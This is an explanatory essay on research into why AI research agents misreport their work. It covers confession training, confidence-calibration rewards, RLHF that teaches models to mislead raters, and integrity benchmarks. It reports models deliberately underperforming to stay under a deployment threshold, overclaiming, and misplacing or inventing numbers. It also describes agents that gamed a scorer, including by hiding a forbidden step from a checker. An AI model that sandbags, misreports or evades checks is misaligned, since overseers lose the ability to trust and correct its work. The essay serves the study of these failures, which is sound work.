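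OpenAI then tested the confession-trained model on tasks that differed from those in training and were designed to provoke hacking, scheming, invented facts and violations of instructions. Averaged across these tests, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That figure is apparently a share of all responses, including those without misbehavior. If a model misbehaved in 20% of its responses, a 4.4% rate would mean that it failed to confess in about 22% of those.

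Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a later, somewhat improved training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, its confessions became more likely to name a specific goal it had failed to meet and less likely to express uncertainty about whether anything had gone wrong. Such training might help research agents that treat a fatal flaw as just another limitation.

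Results got worse on one test, which told the model that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, giving it a reason to do badly on purpose. After training, the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. A grader can check whether an answer is wrong much more easily than why the model gave it, so confession training may improve reports about actions more than about motives. That would limit its value for finding the cause of a failure.

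OpenAI reports that almost all of the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. The model also often confessed to faults that it had hidden in its main answer. These findings suggest that the incentives attached to the main answer could keep the model from disclosing faults it knew about, but that a reward for honesty couldn't make it confess to faults it hadn't noticed.

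The second cause probably matters more in research than in OpenAI's tests. Those tests were meant to provoke misconduct, and blatant misconduct is easier to confess. Fei and colleagues' agents often missed fatal flaws, so they could not have confessed them. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the questions it is asked in a confession but not mention problems nobody thought to ask about. For example, a list of goals taken from the instructions would include "compare the two models" but might leave out "check that the baseline learned anything".

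It is also unclear whether training made the model more honest or only more thorough. That depends on why confessions failed before training. If the untrained model was also mostly confused, training probably taught it to check more carefully, and the improvement reflects better detection. If the untrained model had been concealing faults it knew about, the result would support the incentive explanation more strongly.

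Prompting a model for a self-report without training it to give one doesn't necessarily work. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes a replication of an experiment on deceptive reporting. In the replication, the prompt required the model to fill in a structured record of what it had done along with its answer, and the record mirrored the answer's prose. Confessions, unlike this record, come after the answer and have their own reward, and either difference could matter.

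Confession training has another drawback as a test of cause. It changes the weights that produce the main answer, so the model that confesses is not quite the model that misbehaved. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so the training can't change the original behaviour. A research group could add such an adapter to an existing agent and use it to report on runs the agent had already finished. However, the adapter could still learn to find errors that the agent had never noticed.

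### Rewarding accurate confidence

A confession covers work already done, but an agent deciding whether to continue also needs a sound estimate of its chance of success. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives it no incentive to provide one, because the reward does not depend on stated confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer and receives

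reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right, and it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while claiming certainty gives −0.40.

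The choice of penalty matters because another standard one, which uses the logarithm of the stated probability, would encourage deliberate mistakes. Under it, the honest 30% answer would earn about −0.31 on average, while an answer the model knew to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have to guess. The first three result columns are for these questions, and the last three are averages for six other sets of questions.

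| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness had a calibration error equal to its error rate, 37% on the training task and 46% elsewhere, which means its stated confidence was practically 100% every time. Its calibration error on the training task fell only because it got more answers right. Rewarding accurate confidence almost eliminated calibration error on that task and halved it elsewhere compared with the original model, with almost no loss of accuracy.

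The same experiment suggests that the overconfident model had information about whether its answers were right that its stated confidence didn't reflect. Damani and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer as it wrote them. On the training task, these word probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with only 0.50 for the model's stated confidence. Training for accurate confidence raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.69, close to that of the overconfident model's word probabilities. On the other sets of questions, word probabilities reached only 0.60, so the new reward probably did teach some additional skill there.

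This is weaker than an incentive to overclaim. The correctness reward didn't score the model's confidence, so it neither penalised nor favoured exaggerated confidence, and a bad habit can survive training when the reward does nothing to discourage it.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two recent calibration rewards are not proper scoring rules, so a model doesn't necessarily earn the most reward by stating its true chance of success. If a model stays overconfident after training with one of these rewards, the reward's design may be the cause.

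*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applies the idea to tasks with many steps. At each step, the agent states the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, and training scores this estimate against the outcome. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Before training, the spread of the model's word probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments, so some of the information was already in the model, as in Damani and colleagues' experiment.

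A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, so part of the improvement may have come from detecting that a run had gone on long. With the effects of these two factors removed, the trained model still scored 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model was close to chance.

When the agent trained by acting in one of these environments, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. But it still had difficulty telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, which is what an overly persistent agent needs to do. Unlike general overconfidence, this difficulty looks more like a missing ability than knowledge the agent has but doesn't express. Calibration training might help an agent decline a project that is too hard, but would do much less to help it notice on the second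 day that its current approach isn't working.

### Training on human approval

Research reports rarely come with an answer key, so developers may have to use human judgement as the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when raters can make mistakes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on raters' preferences.

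In one experiment, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote programs, and its reward depended on the two simplest tests for each problem, because human raters mostly wrote simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

Wen and colleagues trained a model with a reward model based on general human preferences. People then approved of 9.4 percentage points more of its answers about stories, although it was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% for stories and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people thought of. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled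 people far less, which is strong evidence that the reward was responsible.

The result on stories is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it cut off the stories very early. In their post on ICLR Blogposts, they estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could score only how plausible the argument sounded. When they reran the original experiment, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

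Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the study with human raters, and they retrained the model in only one of the three original settings. In the programming experiment, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problems but didn't rerun the training.

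Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was a deliberate part of the design, although the 2024 paper doesn't mention it. The design is a poor model of ordinary RLHF, but it may be closer to how research is graded, where someone reads a report and never sees the code or data behind it. A reward based on Luo and colleagues' paper-only auditor would have much the same defect as the reward in the story experiment.

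But limited information doesn't always cause accuracy to fall as reward rises. Chandna and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 with the shortened stories and the reward model that saw none of the text. Its accuracy stayed close to random, yet the pattern didn't return, so something about the older model or the way it answered also contributed. The story experiment now gives little support to the claim that standard approval training makes models misleading. The programming result is more relevant to agents and nobody has overturned it, but it needs a proper replication.

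It is also uncertain whether these models knew that their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had detected deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their trained model. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe worked after training, but they had fitted it to the task itself. A model that can't see the relevant part of a story can only guess the answer. Training may have taught it to argue well for that guess rather than to hide the truth, in which case getting it to confess would not reveal the right answer.

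### Teaching research judgment

If agents lack judgment, rewarding honesty would make their reports more candid, but they would still choose projects badly. Researchers have begun to train judgment directly by having models compare papers or ideas whose later success is known.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, rewarded a model for predicting which of two papers from the same field and period had received significantly more citations. Accuracy for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, about the same as GPT-5.4 Thinking's. On papers from 2025, after the training period, it rose from 71.7% to 83.1%, so the model hadn't only memorised well-known papers.

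Some of the smaller models' gains are less impressive than they look. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. One small Qwen model scored only 5.3% before training, so it must have strongly preferred one position. Part of its rise to 61.9% came from losing that preference.

Citations are also an incomplete measure of good research, because they depend on whether a topic is fashionable and don't show whether the evidence supports the claim. The model was given only titles and abstracts, so it couldn't learn that six failed signals don't prove that no signal exists.

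*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used a more objective measure, benchmark scores. Models read a research goal and two ideas, then predicted which idea would score higher. The 11,488 pairs of ideas came from papers with known results. An 8-billion-parameter model trained directly on the correct labels reached 77.1% accuracy on new pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without this training. GPT-5's general capability had therefore not given it the same judgment.

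Mule and colleagues first trained the model with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct predictions. It learned ways to earn the reward without completing its reasoning. They then gave it examples of complete reasoning before using reinforcement learning, and it reached 71.35% with an explanation for each choice.

These experiments favour missing judgment over the other explanations for poor choices of project. The models were comparing other people's ideas, so they had no draft to protect or result to exaggerate, and training on past outcomes made them better at it. But they chose between two clearly described ideas, both from published work. An agent in the middle of a project has to think of the alternatives itself and judge whether its own small experiment fairly tested any of them.

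The best evidence on whether better judgment carries over to an agent's own ideas comes from Tong and colleagues' second model, which proposes follow-up research for a given paper. It writes several ideas, the trained judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. After this training, an ensemble of judges preferred its ideas to the original model's. This is a step from judging ideas to proposing them, but the evaluation measured how promising the ideas looked, and nobody carried them out. Training against a judge could also teach the model to write persuasive abstracts, much as Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to satisfy simple tests.

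Choosing better among an agent's ideas can't help if all of them are poor. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from six recent models with the directions that human research communities took in four areas of computer science. The models fell well short of the human level. Giving them more information about the field made their proposals more varied but hardly brought them closer to human research. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap either. This suggests that a trained judge would often have to choose from a list without the best options, although similarity to human research is an imperfect measure of quality, since a valuable idea might be one that people missed.

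No experiment has yet shown that training a model to compare ideas makes it abandon its own failing approach sooner, or keep a promising one after a weak test. A direct trial would give agents with and without this training the same open-ended project, and have experts grade their choices of which hypotheses to test, drop and return to. Grading only the final paper would mix the quality of those choices with the quality of the writing.

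### Rewards for long projects

Nearly all of these experiments use tasks that take one answer or a few dozen steps. Longer projects may create incentives that short ones don't. A developer often gives a single reward at the end of a run, which strengthens everything the agent did along the way. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that this could encourage overclaiming if a grader prefers reports in which the agent claims to have finished over reports in which it admits leaving work undone.

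That paper also suggests that overclaiming could arise without any mistaken reward. If the training tasks are so short that the model always finishes the work it reports, "I checked all the files" is always true during training. The reward then never distinguishes between checking the files and saying so. On a task with thousands of files, the model might still make this claim after it has stopped checking. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the paper doesn't show that either one occurred when a real model was trained.

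Developers could check whether training rewarded an agent for overclaiming, because they have the rewards and the earlier versions of their models. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't have the reward. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), even teams that release a research agent with its training data typically don't publish a version of the reward that others can run.

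An outside group could still run a useful version of the experiment with an open model. It would train two copies on the same research tasks, one with a grader that reads only the report and the other with a grader that also checks the code and logs. A third copy, trained on the same tasks with random rewards, would show how much the extra training changes behaviour by itself. The group would measure how well the model finds flaws in other agents' projects before training, then repeat the test on all three copies afterwards. If only the copy with the report-reading grader began to overclaim, and it could still find flaws in other agents' work, the reward would have changed its honesty without damaging its judgment. If the copy with the stricter grader became both more honest and better at finding flaws, the reward would have taught it a skill, and its improvement would be much weaker evidence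 of what the original model could already do.

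## Whether more capable models fail less

Outsiders can't rerun a company's training, but they can compare the resulting models. If these failures become rarer as models become more capable, developers may only have to wait. If equally capable models fail at very different rates, how companies build them must also matter.

The broadest comparison is in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted every problem, each with the original paper, its code and data, the full list of conditions, ample computing power and no time limit. If an agent stopped before judging its work complete, software restarted it, up to five times.

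OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which also powered one of the nine agents, then graded the 135 papers. It used one list of criteria for integrity, such as whether every number can be traced to a log, and another for the scientists' requirements. No paper met all the criteria, and 114 failed the integrity check.

| Model | Integrity criteria met | Papers that met all of them (of 15) | Scientists' criteria met |
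|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 74.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 51.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 44.3% |

A paper passes only if it meets every integrity criterion, about 18 on average, so the number of passing papers can stay near zero even as agents improve. If the criteria were independent, an agent that met each one 65% of the time would pass with probability 0.65¹⁸ ≈ 0.0004, and one that met each 85% of the time would pass with probability 0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05, which is still fewer than one paper in 15 on average. The share of criteria met is a better measure of change.

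By that measure, Anthropic's models did not improve steadily across three successive versions of Opus, all run in the same scaffold. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of scientists' criteria met rose by almost seven points, while the share of integrity criteria met fell by almost six, a drop small enough to be chance. Opus 5.5 then gained 31 points on integrity and 13 on the scientists' criteria. Honesty and scientific ability can evidently improve together, but improving one doesn't guarantee improving the other.

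### The gap between developers

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 met similar shares of the scientists' criteria, 74.9% and 71.0%, but Sol's papers met 88.7% of the integrity criteria and Fable 5's met only 66.5%. Capability alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference in honesty. The companies probably do something differently, most likely in training.

The nature of the failures also makes missing judgment an unlikely cause. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) analysed the judge's published verdicts. In typical cases, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions where the agent had run nine. Avoiding such errors takes no research judgment. The agents had also read the integrity rules in advance. Claude Opus 5 had written the first draft of the rules, which the scientists then edited, yet all 15 of its papers broke them.

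Lee and colleagues read 64 trajectories and found overly lenient self-checks in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of method at two settings, but its launch script left out one setting. It then based its completeness check on the script instead of the plan, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete and failed to detect that four planned runs had never started.

In 34 of the trajectories, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported this instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's new method beat the baseline in one test, lost to it when fitted to the full dataset, and did worse on all three additional materials. After trying at length to improve the method, Sol wrote a paper about these results. It reported the failure openly but should have started again with another approach. Lee and colleagues say the sample covers all nine agents, but they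 drew it from 105 papers, the number that seven agents would produce. The sample may therefore leave out the two newest models.

Lost context doesn't explain the differences well either. Longer runs produced less trustworthy papers overall, but mainly because the weaker agents took longer. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared runs by the same agent and adjusted for the task, the link almost disappeared.

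Training is the most likely explanation for the gap between developers, but this is unproven. The scientists' criteria are an imperfect measure of capability, because they also cover records that a careless agent won't keep. The companies' models also ran in different scaffolds. Ríos-García and colleagues found that scaffolds had a small effect, but they compared two similar loops, so their result is weak evidence here. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also report that the software's completion check failed much more often for some Claude agents than for others, so some agents may have had fewer chances to correct their work.

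Another problem is that GPT-6 Astra was the judge and gave its own papers the best marks, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, while Astra had passed 6. The table shows the share of integrity criteria that each judge marked as failed.

| Papers by | Judged by GPT-6 Astra | Judged by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | 3.5% | 1.3% |
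| Anthropic's models | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Compared with Astra, the Claude judge was most lenient towards Claude's papers, though this could be chance. But it still found the fewest failures in OpenAI's papers, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the developers' ranking. The number of papers that pass does clearly depend on the judge.

An earlier study found the same order without relying on an AI judge alone. Zhang and colleagues had three agents write 117 computer science papers, and two people compared each paper with its files, using AI reviews as an aid. The paper disagreed with its files in 5% of cases for Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and 77% for Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5. Fabricated or incorrect references appeared in 8%, 36% and 72% of their papers, respectively.

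Codex was the most honest of the three but not the most rigorous. Its experiments were too small in 41% of its papers, compared with 26% for Claude Code and 82% for Kimi Code. It also planned the fewest experiments, about six per project, compared with eleven for Claude Code and thirteen for Kimi Code. This may explain part of its honesty, because an agent that attempts less has less to misreport. Greenblatt's readers had a similar impression of Codex.

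Even if training caused these gaps, it didn't necessarily do so by rewarding overclaiming. OpenAI may have removed a bad incentive or taught its models to keep better records.

### Where the wrong numbers come from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested whether agents invent numbers or misplace real ones. They checked 256 numbers from 18 papers against the agents' files and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else. One paper gave the baseline's score as the new method's, and another reported a standard deviation from a different run as an error rate. After weighting to represent all the numbers in the papers, the share of misplaced values was 81%. They conclude that the agents mostly did the work and then attached results to the wrong experiments, which would suggest careless checking more than dishonesty.

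Their control weakens this conclusion. They made each number wrong by adding seven units in its last decimal place, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. The files contain so many values that an invented number would usually have a match. If the agents had invented all 53 numbers, about 47 would have appeared in the files by chance, and the annotators found 47.

Some of the matches are unlikely to be coincidences, such as a score identical to the baseline's. Others probably are, such as one paper's overhead factor of 1.57, which matched a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. It is therefore unknown how many of the numbers were misplaced and how many were invented.

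The direction of the errors would be more informative. Careless errors should make results look worse about as often as better, while errors caused by an incentive to impress should mostly make them look better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues have published their labels, so someone could count the errors in each direction.

They also wrote a program that certifies a number when the labels around it in the agent's files match the words around it in the paper. It certified 76% of Astra's numbers and 63% of Sol's, but only 8% to 17% of those from each of the other seven agents. This seems to be some evidence of a gap that doesn't depend on an AI judge, but the program favours agents that label their files clearly, and human annotators found that most of the numbers it couldn't certify were correct.

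Tidy files may account for part of the gap. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the program works equally well on every agent's files, because in their labelled samples it certified about half of the correct numbers both for Sol and for the others. But they deliberately drew about 40% of the sampled numbers from those the program had certified, which would make the two rates similar even if the program worked much better on Sol's files.

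### What each explanation forecasts

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) warn in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. They argue that a measured capability doesn't become outdated in the same way, because later models add to it. That is reasonable for skills such as proving theorems, but honesty may be different because a new round of training can reduce it, as may have happened between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

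If agents fail because they lack judgment, their research should improve as they become more capable or as developers train them on longer projects. Each new version of Opus met a larger share of the scientists' criteria than the one before, and GPT-6 Astra met a larger share than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the scientists had chosen the questions and set the standards, so these scores leave out much of the judgment that research requires.

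More resources alone seem less likely to reduce these failures. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same failures with and without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol's experiments were again too small. When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on faster hardware, its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

Training on long projects could help, but it would be slow, because the final result of a five-day project is weak evidence of which decisions were good. Developers could learn more from each project by rewarding individual decisions, such as whether to drop a hypothesis, when they already know how the idea turned out.

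If weak control is the main problem, a better scaffold should help even today's models, and more capable models might still continue despite problems they had noticed unless something forced them to stop. Lee and colleagues' restarts were a poor test of this because the agent decided whether its own work was complete.

If training rewarded overclaiming, more capable models could become more persuasive without becoming more honest. In the earlier calculation, where an honest report earned 0.3 points and a detected overclaim lost 1 point, overclaiming scored higher on average if graders caught fewer than 35% of overclaims. Suppose a grader catches 50% of a weak model's overclaims but only 25% of a stronger model's. Training with the same rewards would favor honest reports from the weak model and overclaims from the stronger one. To prevent this, developers would have to improve their graders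 as fast as their models.

A model trained against a judge that mostly checks headline results could learn to get those right and take less care elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 may be an early example. It met about as many integrity criteria as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge that scored the integrity criteria had only two or three per paper about tracing numbers, so it mostly checked headline results.

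Another possible explanation is that Opus 5.5 reported its results correctly but labelled its files badly. Only 1% of its numbers appeared nowhere in its result files, compared with 4.5% for Opus 5. An annotator could check a random sample of headline and minor numbers from both models. Improvement only on the headline numbers would support the incentive explanation, while equal improvement on both would suggest that Opus 5.5 had become better at checking its work.

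A change in rewards could also explain a sudden improvement such as the 31-point rise from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, but so could better training in record-keeping, and only Anthropic knows what it changed. Rewarding confessions separately would help a developer tell these explanations apart, though confessions reveal only the faults that a model has noticed.

### AI reviewers as a training signal

Better rewards require graders that can recognise good research. Kirgis and colleagues suggested using AI reviewers for this, but their own referee never accepted a draft. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between attempts, so a model learns nothing from a reviewer that rejects them all. What matters is

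acceptance rate for sound papers − acceptance rate for unsound papers

A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.

Zhang and colleagues tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer on 200 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its reviews favoured acceptance for 76% of the papers the conference accepted and 52% of those it rejected, a difference of 24 points. The equivalent difference for the text-only referees in the agents' own journal was only about 6 points, if objecting to the relevant flaw counts as a rejection.

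A model could learn from a 24-point difference if nothing else affected the verdict, but Zhang and colleagues found that the reviewer also favoured polished writing and plausible claims without verifying the experiments. If good writing raises the acceptance rate more than sound experiments do, and is easier to produce, training will mostly improve the writing.

Lee and colleagues' criteria partly solve this problem. Their judge reads the code and logs and can give partial credit, so training could reward a paper that meets 80% of the criteria more than one that meets 60%, even though both fail.

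They compared this judge with the scientists, who read follow-ups by three of the agents without knowing which agent wrote each one. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had achieved their goals, and the judge agreed with all of them. On weaknesses that a journal reviewer would raise, it agreed with about 80% of the criticisms that its criteria covered. Agreement fell to 64–69% on scientific quality and impact. Agents rewarded according to this judge would therefore probably learn to keep honest records sooner than they learned what makes research valuable.

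The comparison doesn't show whether the judge would accept good work, because it counted only criticisms and none of the agents' papers was good enough to pass. The scientists could test this by carrying out a few of the follow-ups themselves and adding their own papers, in the same format, to the set. If the judge rejected those too, training against it would reward something other than good research.

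### Delegating alignment research

AI companies hope to use agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They have had some success where a program can score the result. Anthropic reports that its agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

A larger study is Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, inventing training methods and trying them out. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training, after which separate software scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark,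 the software calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean of these results, so that an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easy benchmarks. Results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.55 but a geometric mean of 0.32.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour on deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

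Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with humans was uneven. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, and some of those scores were high by luck. If all 150 methods had been equally good, the best score would have been about 2.6 standard errors too high. Picking the best score therefore inflates the agents' lead, though it wouldn't explain their success on unseen benchmarks.

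The tabular agent, which gave up its search early, ran on the same model. Chen and colleagues' agents kept proposing methods, probably because they could see from a score when one had failed. They also started each attempt in a fresh session, with notes on earlier results but not the earlier reasoning.

Their scaffold also included an outside check that should help with weak control. Before each trial, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and another copy of Opus 4.8 compared it with the code. If the two differed, the agent couldn't get a score. In Lee and colleagues' study, which had no check to block mismatches, the paper and the code disagreed in all 15 of Opus 4.8's submissions. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, and it is unknown how many mismatches the checker missed. But the same check would be easy to try on Lee and colleagues' problems.

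Even with these safeguards, Chen and colleagues had to exclude 2.4% of 1,601 trajectories for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark. Still others hid a forbidden step from the checker, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

People had also done much of the difficult work in advance, using their judgment to choose the faults and find good benchmarks for them. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. When they had several good benchmarks, starting from an experienced researcher's idea didn't help further.

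Chen and colleagues have narrowed their claim accordingly. Their first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Much of alignment research deals with problems that don't fit that description. For example, nobody has a reliable score for whether researchers have found everything a model knows but doesn't say, or whether people can safely supervise a system whose work they can't evaluate.

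### Honest mistakes

Greenblatt worries that on such problems, agents will put more effort into appearing to succeed than into succeeding. One reply to his post argues that honest mistakes could be the greater danger. Agents that care too much about appearances behave this way on ordinary tasks too, where users notice and complain, so developers have both the evidence and the motive to fix it. If developers succeed, the agents will try their best but still won't reliably solve the hard problems. They will produce wrong solutions that look right to people and to themselves, and everyday use won't reveal the mistakes.

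The tabular agent's paper, candid but unsound in its conclusion, shows what such a mistake can look like. In safety research, this kind of error could do serious harm because the null result is often the reassuring one. Researchers might report that tests found no sign of deception when the tests were too weak to detect it. The agents in the large research community often made this mistake.

Small error rates also add up when studies build on one another. Suppose a safety case depends on ten studies, and each has a 10% chance of containing a serious error. The chance of at least one error is

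1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors reduces this to about 0.18, but a reviewer model that shares the authors' blind spots and catches only 20% reduces it only to about 0.57.

A good check should keep catching honest mistakes, because an agent that is trying to be right has no reason to avoid it. But if training rewards reports that get past the check, the agent will learn to make errors that the check misses, and the check will become less useful over time.

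A trained incentive may also become harder to see. Developers might remove overclaiming only from tasks they can grade, leaving agents that seem honest in everyday use but still exaggerate in research nobody can score. Fewer user complaints would then be weak evidence that either problem was gone.

Researchers can look for honest mistakes before they rely on the agents. They could build a model with a hidden fault, ask agents to investigate it, and count how often the agents wrongly declare it safe. They could also repeat Kirgis and colleagues' method with unpublished alignment results. Both tests use problems whose answers someone already knows, so success would be only partial evidence that the agents can handle harder problems.

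People would still have to review the agents' work, and there could be far too much of it. Gusev and Bernal Neira let groups of agents work in several fields for a few weeks, and estimate that they would need months to review the output. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a proof assistant had verified some of the results. Most alignment claims aren't theorems, so a proof assistant can't verify them.

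If a team can't read every report, reading a random sample would work better than concentrating on reports that look suspicious, because honest mistakes don't look suspicious. If 5% of reports contain a serious error, a random sample of 20 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one of them. The readers must still recognise the error, which is least likely on questions where experts disagree about what good work looks like.
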